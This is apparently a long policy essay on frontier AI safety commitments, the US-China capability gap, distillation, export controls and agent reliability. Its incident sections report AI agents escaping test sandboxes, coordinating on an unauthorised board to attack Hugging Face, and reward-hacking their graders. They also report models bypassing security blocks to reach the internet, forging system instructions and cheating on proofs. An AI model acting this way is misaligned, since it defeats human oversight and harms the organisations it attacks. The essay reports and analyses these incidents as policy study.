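In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards a model would need at each one. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, Anthropic would pause training until the safeguards caught up. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both companies promised to test models for dangerous abilities and to strengthen protections when a model reached a set level.

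Also in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company promised to publish a similar framework, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below the limits it had set. One signatory was the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

This looks like a race to the top that Anthropic started without having the most capable model, which in 2023 was OpenAI's GPT-4. Governments also pushed for safety policies. Britain asked the leading companies to publish theirs before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, so some might have written one without Anthropic's example.

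Signing a commitment is also easier than carrying it out. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral signed in Seoul, but two years later expert reviewers gave both an F in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

Early on, some supporters of these policies warned against expecting much of them. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared them to the first version of a software product, which a company releases early and improves as it finds faults. He accepted that they were often vague and thinly justified. Nuclear power and other mature industries assess risk far more rigorously, but he thought AI companies might need decades of research to reach that standard. He suggested judging companies by how often they revised their policies and whether they eventually answered the questions they had left open.

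In the most recent example of copying, Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same less than a day later. Amodei wanted these evaluators to examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished models, and to report incidents. According to Amodei, they had started work at Anthropic by late November.

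The companies have found it harder to deliver everything they promised. Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that neither company is giving evaluators everything an employee can see. He doesn't accuse them of bad faith, since they have trade secrets to protect and wide access is expensive and annoying to arrange.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Even with these conditions, a leading company could lower its standards because a competitor behind it was careless.

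Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It promised instead to publish plans for its safety work and reports on the risks of its models.

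Anthropic's own rules include the idea that a lead makes caution possible. But its promise to stop lapses in a close race, when Anthropic itself says the pressure to skip tests is greatest. If every frontier company adopted the same rule and the top two were level, neither would have promised to stop.

Google DeepMind and Meta have loosened their commitments too. *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun, reported that the Future of Life Institute found all four companies had recently weakened or abandoned their "red lines", the levels of risk at which they had said they would stop development. The institute fears that other companies will now feel pressure to lower their standards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a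 lasting replacement ready.

Karnofsky expected companies to revise their policies as they came to understand the risks better, so a change isn't automatically a retreat. But OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's new condition both concern what competitors do rather than how dangerous a model is.

In Gan's model, one company slowing down alone produces about a quarter of the safety benefit of a common rule. The companies could cite this as partial support for the argument that a lone pause achieves little while rivals carry on. But the benefit is still real, and a company that gives it up is protecting its position in the race.

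### Agents that attacked real organisations

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began during a test of how well OpenAI's agents could hack. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents first got out of their sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, through an internet-connected internal tool for downloading software. Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that OpenAI identified a main cause as reward hacking, which means finding a way to score well without doing the task as intended. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game, and it circled a lagoon hitting the same three targets, which earned more points than finishing the race. According to METR, the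 agents in July seemed to be attacking Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test would score them.

The economic damage was small, but Amodei was worried that agents had sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. He said less serious incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. The tests dated back to April.

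These incidents count against the idea that a leading company will have time to be careful. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the leaders, and both made basic mistakes in isolating their tests. Hurry may not have caused the mistakes, since people also misconfigure computers when they have plenty of time. A leader's models are also the first capable of such attacks, so a follower with equally poor precautions might have had no incident to report.

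### Why companies slowed down

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a few partners in April 2026 because of the model's hacking skills, although no incident or order had prompted the decision. A lead may have helped, since a company has less reason to rush a release if customers can't buy a similar model elsewhere.

By June the US government was intervening directly. On 12 June it barred Anthropic from releasing Mythos to foreigners, and it lifted the ban on 30 June, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI then limited the preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the government wanted time to assess what the model could do. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Officials were interested in the two companies because of their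 leads, but the companies did not choose these delays.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in August, after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted its outside cyber evaluations and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

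A second escape led to a wider pause in September. An internal OpenAI model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models, and said the pause hurt it competitively. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

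In this case, OpenAI's own tests prevented a release before an accident happened, as a safety policy should. But the tests came after two escapes in one summer, when any company would have been watching for this fault. A lead may have made it easier to shelve the model, but it can't have been the whole reason, because OpenAI was also near the front before July, when it let hundreds of agents reach the internet.

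On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted its next generation of models to meet a higher standard of alignment and security than the company could yet achieve.

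UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes how Anthropic is using the pause. Dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to working on safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following them. The company has fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make their weights harder to steal. Smaller research projects continue and will recover some of the lost time. Amodei said the delay would last longer if security had not improved enough by January.

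Of all the pauses in 2026, this one comes closest to what supporters of a lead predict. A company near the front slowed down without an accident or an order and moved people to safety work. But other explanations are possible. Anthropic had seen its agents attack three organisations earlier in the year. It had also raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days before the announcement, so it could afford to wait. And Amodei had been arguing for slower development since September, so it would have looked odd for his company to carry on at full speed.

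The six-week delay has little effect on the American lead over China, which is about 28 weeks. Even if every American company had stopped and no Chinese company had, the delay would have reduced that lead by roughly a fifth. Since only Anthropic stopped, the delay mostly weakens its position against OpenAI and Google.

OpenAI responded within hours but did not announce a matching delay. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with new safeguards before each further step. They also asked for common standards, so that companies that spend longer testing their systems don't lose out to faster ones. A company that felt secure in its lead would have less need for that protection.

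### Leaders and followers compared

If being ahead makes companies more careful, the leading companies should have better safety practices than those behind them. The Future of Life Institute's index allows a rough comparison. For the summer 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public information and the companies' survey answers. Scores use the American grade-point scale, from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

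Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a score of 2.66, a C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C. Meta was fourth with a D+, followed by the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek all failed.

The gap between the top three companies and the rest is widest in work that a company has to organise for itself. All three got a C+ for assessing risks, and no other company did better than a D+, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute. But even the leaders did badly on existential safety, which covers preparations for AI that people might be unable to control. The best grade there was a D+, and six of the nine companies got an F. The institute had already described a growing divide between the same three companies and the rest in the previous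 edition of its assessment (*AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, 2025).

The bottom three companies come from three different countries, so nationality explains less of the ranking than one might expect. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in half a year, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth.

The index measures what companies disclose and how they govern themselves, so a good grade doesn't mean that a model is safe to use. A company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing will score badly. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, and they took the last four places. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the method doesn't suit companies that publish their models' weights. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, though outside experts assign the grades.

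Openness has some value of its own. Mowshowitz says the risk reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google publish often contain alarming or embarrassing facts about the companies. A company that wanted only to look safe would leave these out. But he doubts that a law requiring such reports could stop xAI or Meta from writing one that met the rules and revealed little.

The leaders therefore do more for safety than most followers, but not necessarily because they lead. Amodei founded Anthropic to build AI carefully, years before it had one of the best models. Large companies can also afford more safety staff, and the public and the government watch them more closely. Any of these factors could earn a company good grades without a lead.

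We can't observe the same company with and without a lead, so the closest substitute is to follow one company as its position changes. Anthropic made an unconditional promise to pause in 2023, when it was behind, and made the promise conditional in 2026, when it was at or near the front. Taken alone, this suggests that success made the company less careful, but the promise had also become much more expensive to keep. In 2023 no model was close to the dangerous levels, and by 2026 a pause could have cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

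### Safeguards on Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body whose test of a DeepSeek model Anthropic cites, has since tested newer Chinese models. CAISI tests the models themselves, so publishing long documents doesn't improve a company's results.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) evaluates what was probably the most capable model with published weights when Z.ai released it in June. CAISI uses the results of many tests to estimate an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is then 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), which is one half when ability and difficulty are equal. On this scale, GLM-5.2 was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 overall, and with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026 in cyber skills.

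The results for its safeguards were mixed:

- **Malicious requests.** CAISI made 30 requests for help with obviously hostile hacking, then repeated them with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times.
- **Writing attacks step by step.** On ten tasks that involved building working attacks on browser software, with no hostile purpose stated, it never refused.
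- **Sensitive biology.** It answered more of these questions than the American models and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models.
- **Agent hijacking.** In these attacks, someone hides instructions in an email or document that an agent will read. None of 31 public attacks worked. Attacks designed specifically for GLM-5.2 took more attempts than on other models with published weights, but fewer than on American models.

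A follower can therefore improve its safeguards without catching up first. In 2025, CAISI found DeepSeek's models far easier to hijack than American ones, but a different Chinese company has now done much better. Being behind doesn't fully explain that company's weaker protection in biology, because the American models in the comparison included Opus 4.6, which is older than GLM-5.2 and has similar cyber skills.

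The comparison slightly favours the American companies. CAISI tested their models with all the filters that ordinary customers face, but ran the Chinese models on its own computers without adding any. Someone who downloads GLM-5.2 would use it the same way, though Z.ai's own service might block more. But anyone who downloads the weights can also remove the safeguards altogether, so the tests understate how easily people could misuse the model.

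CAISI also has a stake in the outcome, because its duties include advancing American leadership in AI. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests CAISI may have a political agenda. CAISI reported that the capability gap was widening, while an index by the independent firm Artificial Analysis showed it roughly constant. That dispute doesn't concern safeguards, but it is a reason for other laboratories to repeat the tests.

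Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so a real one would probably be harder to break into.

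For now, a follower's weak safeguards do less damage because its models are less capable, but that protection disappears as followers improve. GLM-5.2, released only a month before Kimi K3, had reached step 11.

### Whether Chinese companies compete on safety

A race to the top across borders would require Chinese companies to want a reputation for safety, and there are some signs that they do. In September, Alibaba published a comparison of its latest model with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai on whether they would try to leave a sandbox to find answers. Z.ai's model was the most inclined to try, according to Colville, though Alibaba's also tried. Alibaba was competing on safety by publishing a rival's bad result next to its own slightly better one.

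DeepSeek has disclosed more about its agents' misbehaviour than other Chinese developers. It reported that a model got around the company's block on the code-sharing site GitHub, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. MiniMax, for example, described how its models cheated on mathematical proofs but did not say whether they tried to leave their sandboxes.

Companies also take part in tests organised by CAICT, a research institute under the Chinese government. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT updates its safety tests more regularly than two other Chinese projects do, partly because it works with an industry alliance that involves companies.

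Customers give Chinese companies little reason to go further on safety. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Americans choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. Safety was not among the main reasons. The committee recommends building an American alternative, so it has an interest in presenting Chinese models as a threat, but it has no obvious motive to understate how much their safety attracts customers.

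Pressure is more likely to come from the state. Kendra Schaefer, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, argues on the Trivium China Podcast, in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, that Beijing takes the dangers seriously and plans a lot of regulation, but refuses to accept that China's own progress is the problem. On 30 September, Zeng Yi, who directs a safety institute under the Beijing city government, warned in a Communist Party newspaper of a "Chernobyl moment" for AI. He wanted no one to deploy superintelligence until scientists had confirmed that people could control it. Z.ai's Tang Jie, by contrast, has said his company's goal is superintelligence and AI that improves itself.

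State control can also hide problems. Z.ai used to publish a list of software weaknesses its model had found, but it took the list down and says it will report future findings through government databases. Chinese companies must report serious cyber incidents to the authorities, who don't have to tell the public. No Chinese company has admitted to an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, and no outside evaluator has found evidence of one. But the public learned of that attack from the victim, Hugging Face, before OpenAI gave its own account. A Chinese victim might not be free to speak, so the absence of reports is weak evidence that Chinese developers have had fewer incidents.

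## How far a leader speeds up the developers behind it

Followers copy a leader's safety practices, but they also reuse its methods, train on its models' answers, hire its staff and may try to steal its work. The more they depend on these shortcuts, the harder it is for the leader to stay ahead, but the more they would slow down if the leader slowed down.

ChinaTalk compares following a leading AI developer to drafting in cycling, where a rider behind the leader meets less wind and keeps up with less effort. Following helps a developer catch up but not overtake, because the developer can copy only what the leader has already done.

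### How progress reaches followers

The best-documented shortcut is distillation, in which a follower sends millions of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all recently reported detecting distillation on their services. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic says its model Claude exchanged more than 151 million messages with Alibaba alone in three months.

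Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can't pass on all of a large model's abilities to a small one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 model, which uses 37 billion of its weights at a time, with smaller models distilled from it. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer get close to the frontier with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Distilled models may also do better on tests than in general use.

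Distillation lets a follower skip part of post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to reason and carry out tasks. This has probably become more valuable as companies have devoted more of their computing power to that stage. Qian cites an estimate that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024. The projected share for late 2026 is 55%.

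American companies have begun to defend against distillation by hiding their models' full reasoning and looking for suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. But ChinaTalk points out that Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and that hidden reasoning protects coding skills poorly. A customer who uses Claude to write software still sees the code and each action the model takes. Followers can run the code to check that it works, then train on it. Coding is also the skill an AI system most needs in order to help build its successor.

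Published methods spread without any contact between companies. Sometimes knowing that something works is enough for other developers to reproduce it. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record. Within months of OpenAI releasing o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own reasoning models, some with several times less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public.

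A follower that copies a leader's method still has to work out what matters and then train a new model, which might take three months. Meanwhile, the leader makes further progress. Leaders also copy followers, especially those that publish their weights.

Followers also save money by waiting. The newest training data and practice tasks for AI agents are expensive, but the firms that make them often sell them to more buyers at lower prices some months later.

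Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and they also share ideas through gossip. This probably helps American rivals more than Chinese ones, since most Chinese researchers who move to American institutions stay there.

### The size of the gap

As scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimates of a gap in months usually look backward, measuring how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level is a forecast, and may be quite different.

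Most recent estimates put Chinese AI models four to eight months behind American ones. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports DeepSeek's estimate for its own V4 model. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* covers a study by Britain's AI Security Institute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* gives the American and British governments' finding on Kimi K3. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, also gives an estimate.

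| Models compared with the American frontier | Date | Months behind | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4, by the company's own estimate | April 2026 | 3–6 | Transformer |
| Leading Chinese models with published weights | July 2026 | 4–7 | NDTV |
| Kimi K3, in cyber skills only | 2026 | about 6 | Council on Foreign Relations |
| Chinese models and models with published weights | August 2026 | about 8 | IFP |
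| Best Chinese models, across dozens of tests | Late 2026 | 6.5 | 80,000 Hours |
| Chinese models, Epoch AI's average | December 2026 | about 7 | ChinaTalk |

These figures are based on released models. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Tang Jie of Z.ai thinks the gap may actually be growing, because American companies have many unreleased models.

Analysts also disagree about the trend. Britain's institute had put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025, so by its measure China is catching up. Epoch AI found a roughly constant lag for models with published weights, while CAISI found a widening one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year. The Chinese model Kimi K3 topped a well-known coding leaderboard in July 2026, but government testers placed it about six months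 behind in cyber skills.

### Why the computing ratios differ

RAND also argued that the real American advantage was the total amount of computing power. Estimates of that advantage vary much more than estimates of the gap between models, mainly because they compare different things:

| What the estimate compares | American advantage |
|---|---|
| Production of AI computing power | 50–100 to 1 |
| All AI chips in the US with Chinese-designed chips in China | 30 to 1 |
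| Top American AI companies with Chinese ones, including rented chips | 16 to 1 |
| The two countries' computing power overall | 9 or 10 to 1 |
| One leading American company with one Chinese counterpart | 3.5 to 1 |

Parrack's figure for the two countries is 9 to 1, close to IFP's 10 to 1. The 16 to 1 figure seems to have started as a comparison of companies. ChinaTalk attributes it to IFP and describes it as the advantage of the top American developers over the Chinese ones. 80,000 Hours applies it to the countries as a whole, which makes the disagreement with Parrack look larger than it is.

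Estimates of the American lead in computing power also depend on which Chinese chips an analyst counts. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, the analyst Aqib Zakaria estimated in October 2026 that the United States had the computing power of more than 30 million Nvidia H100 chips, and that Chinese-designed chips in China had the power of about one million. Chinese companies could use the equivalent of almost another million in data centres abroad, which lowers the ratio to about 15 to 1. They also have Nvidia chips in China, some of them smuggled.

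Nobody knows precisely how much of China's computing power comes from rented chips. In mid-November, ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* put the share at two-fifths. About a week later, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model and put it at one-fifth.

The ratio depends on which companies are compared. Parrack's 3.5 to 1 is for a leading American company and a Chinese counterpart. But Epoch AI calculated that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

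### How far behind China would be on its own

In its December analysis, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers were six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't draft. The calculation starts with the 16-to-1 ratio. Each further step in capability requires several times more computing power, so the expected lead depends on how many times the leader's computing power is double the follower's:

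1. Sixteen is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, so the American companies are four doublings ahead.
2. Going by how capability has grown with computing power in the past, IFP expects such an advantage to produce a lead of about 13 months. That is 3.25 months for each doubling.
3. IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months, which leaves a gap of 6.5 months.
4. At 3.25 months per doubling, 6.5 months is worth two doublings. Distillation therefore helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips.

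ChinaTalk estimates that drafting as a whole saves the developers behind a leader slightly more than 6.5 months, because it includes cheaper data, stolen secrets and borrowed ideas as well as distillation.

The result is sensitive to the ratio. With a ratio of 9 to 1, the same rule would give an expected lead of about ten months, leaving only four months to attribute to copying. Chinese companies might also owe some of their progress to clever engineering. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI doubt that this gives them an advantage, since companies with more computing power can run more experiments and hire the best researchers.

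The value of distillation is the least well-supported number in the calculation. IFP based it on a few experiments, including those with DeepSeek's R1. It later cited a similar figure of seven months from the American AI industry, which wants the government to act against distillation. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict AI models. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi K3 came from distillation rather than the company's own work, as Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss just made the case for export controls* points out.

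### Delaying releases and cutting research

Suppose American companies kept each finished model for an extra six months of safety tests while their research continued. Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer for new models to learn from, which could keep them from nearly catching up. The table shows how many months behind they would be, assuming for simplicity that American companies now release models as soon as they finish them.

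| Situation | Behind the best released American model | Behind the best unreleased American model |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Six-month delay, and Chinese companies lose six months of progress | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| Six-month delay, and Chinese companies lose nothing | 0.5 | 6.5 |

If Chinese companies lost the full six months, the gap between released models would stay the same, but the true gap, between what each side had built, would almost double. According to ChinaTalk, a delay would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it. Chinese companies would probably lose less than six months, since ideas would still spread through publications and job changes, and followers could learn more from the older models they already have access to.

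A very long delay would work less well. If Chinese companies can stay within 13 months of the frontier without help, a nine-month delay would leave them only four months behind the released models.

Delaying a release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack began in an internal test. To slow the arrival of dangerous systems, companies would have to use less computing power for research or limit the use of AI to build better AI.

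At 3.25 months per doubling, halving American companies' computing power for research would shrink the current US lead over China by 3.25 months, or about half. Cutting it to a quarter would erase the full 6.5 months. The real loss should be smaller, because Chinese companies would then have weaker models to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that such restrictions would erase much of the lead but probably not all of it. However, past trends are a poor guide to deep cuts, particularly if AI systems soon do most of the research and computing power determines how many of them a company can run.

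### Parrack's case that the United States can afford to slow down

Parrack argues for relying on the advantage in computing power because he thinks it is large enough to amount to a lead of several years. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies limit the computing power they use for research but continue to supply AI to customers.

More computing power lets a company run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, though the work doesn't divide perfectly. Parrack estimates that an American company with 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart might do research 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. If research speed follows the square root of computing power, the American company could give up half its research computing power and still be about 1.3 times as fast as the Chinese one. The comparison leaves out copying, which lets the Chinese company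 progress faster than its own research would allow.

The United States could also run far more AI. It has nine units of computing power for every one China has. Suppose China uses half a unit for research and an American company uses the same amount. The United States then has 8.5 units left to run AI in its economy and armed forces, and China has half a unit, so the American advantage is 17 to 1. If four American companies each matched the Chinese effort, the advantage would still be 14 to 1.

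Parrack adds that pacing may sacrifice little speed, because haste also causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. A steadier pace might have avoided some of these delays, although nobody has shown that haste caused the failures.

One of the three objections he considers is that China might pool its computing power while American companies could not. At his ratio of nine to one, four American companies with equal shares would each have 2.25 times as much computing power as a single project using everything China has. That is a much smaller advantage, but China could sustain such a project only by using no AI for anything else.

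Export controls might also fail during the slowdown, which is a more serious risk because the whole argument depends on American computing power. The form of pacing Parrack favours would at least be easy to reverse. American companies would still have their chips and could switch them from serving customers to research if China began to close the gap.

The United States might also lose its lead by accident. Parrack argues that even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could deploy about nine times as many AI workers as China, including several AI defenders for each Chinese attacker. This advantage in numbers would help against ordinary cyberattacks, but much less in a fast takeoff, where slightly better AI could quickly become far better.

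### A lead that a thief could take

Distillation takes months and copies a model imperfectly, but a thief who took the model's weights would have the model itself immediately. Parrack therefore argues that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can take much or all of it overnight.

He cites a 2024 RAND report to support his view that AI companies are not on track to protect themselves against a state and would probably need help. In August 2026, IFP still judged that companies could not stop well-funded, state-backed groups from stealing model weights. In April, Anthropic investigated claims that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, according to Security Management, though this would be less serious than the theft of its weights.

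Better protection is possible. IFP reports that RAND has written guidelines for highly secure data centres. RAND estimates that a small trial facility for running models would cost $37–50 million and a full-scale one $277–345 million. Even the larger sum is less than half a percent of what Anthropic raised on the stock market in November. Facilities for training would presumably cost far more, and strict security slows researchers down.

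Weak security also makes it riskier to delay a release, because the longer a company keeps its best model to itself, the more a thief gains by stealing it. A thief would still need many chips to run the model on a large scale, so China's shortage of computing power offers some protection even after a theft. IFP worries most about the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, because a rival could use it to train the next model.

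### Export controls

Controls on chips slow a rival's own research and also limit distillation, since a company with few chips has to train smaller models, which absorb less from the stronger model. The United States and the Netherlands have blocked sales of the most advanced chip-making machines to China since 2019. According to 80,000 Hours, these and other American controls largely explain why the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China.

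China gets much of the difference back by using American chips. 80,000 Hours expects them to provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. IFP lists four routes:

- **Legal sales.** The US government has approved exports of powerful chips such as Nvidia's H200.
- **Smuggling.** Traders send restricted chips to China through other countries.
- **Foreign factories.** Manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan may make chips for firms that secretly act for Chinese buyers.
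- **Renting.** Chinese companies use American chips in data centres abroad. According to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 this way in Thailand.

A November 2026 rule targets the last three. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than a small cluster, about 760 H100s or the equivalent. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up a third of the Chinese computing power suitable for training frontier models. Each tenth of the rented chips that the rule stops would put China's frontier computing power slightly more than a month further behind by the end of 2028, so stopping half would add five or six months. The effect on Chinese models would probably be smaller, because China could still copy the leader.

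Enforcement is uncertain. The rule does not clearly cover data centres inside the United States, so Chinese companies might rent chips in Virginia. It also exempts computing power used to recommend videos and other content, and officials may struggle to check what a data centre is doing.

Critics think controls will eventually make China stronger. Castro (2026) argues in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that Chinese companies decided to stop relying on American technology because of the controls, which also gave Huawei a protected market. Castro heads a think tank whose supporters include corporations, and some American companies lose sales because of the controls.

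Transformer reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a frontier model, but Huawei could supply only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years.

Castro's prediction and Liang's complaint are compatible, because controls can hold China back for several years and also give it a stronger chip industry later. How soon that industry develops depends partly on exports that are still legal. China imported about 90 advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, in each of 2024 and 2025. At that rate, it could approach or reach parity with the United States in making AI chips within a decade, according to *The Lithography Lever*. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would block these sales, but it would need cooperation from allies such as the Netherlands, home to ASML, which makes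 the machines.

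## Whether more capable AI is more reliable and secure

The United States leads in AI capability. That lead directly makes AI safer only if more capable models also make fewer mistakes, stay within their permissions and resist attack. If they do, competing on capability solves part of the safety problem; otherwise, even the leading country has to work on reliability separately.

### Success, consistency and permission

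Developers usually report an agent's average success rate, which doesn't show how predictable the agent is. Suppose two customer-service agents each succeed 60% of the time. The first always succeeds on the same 60% of requests and always fails on the rest. The second has a 60% chance of success on every request. A company can avoid giving the first agent the requests it fails on, but can't predict when the second will fail.

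Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference by running each task several times. They calculate (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average the results. The first agent scores 1, because p is always 1 or 0. The second scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04.

If the second agent tries a request five times, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once but only an 8% chance of succeeding every time. A developer can therefore make the agent look very good or very bad by choosing which figure to publish.

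Real models fall between these extremes. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 attempted tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

An agent can also succeed every time and still exceed its authority. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline's agent that changes a booking without checking the caller's identity, because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the customer, so a test of the outcome would count this as a success, but a thief who guessed a reference could get a booking changed the same way.

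### How small errors add up

Agents do long tasks in many steps, and one mistake can ruin the whole task. If each of 100 steps has an independent 99% chance of going right, the agent finishes without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 90%.

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
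| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each tenfold cut in an AI agent's error rate lets it do tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. Some of what looks like growing capability may therefore be growing reliability.

The calculation assumes that nobody repairs a mistake. If an agent notices and fixes nine out of ten of its errors, its effective reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.9%. A coding agent can often catch and fix errors because it can run the program and see that it fails, but an agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't restore it.

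### What time horizons show

METR tests AI agents on more than a hundred software tasks, measures each task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it, and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to task length. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%.

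If failures came at a constant rate, an agent's chance of success would shrink by the same fraction with every extra hour of a task, and its 80% horizon would be about 0.32 (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5) of its 50% horizon. Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, so a constant failure rate would imply an 80% horizon of more than five hours, but its 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes.

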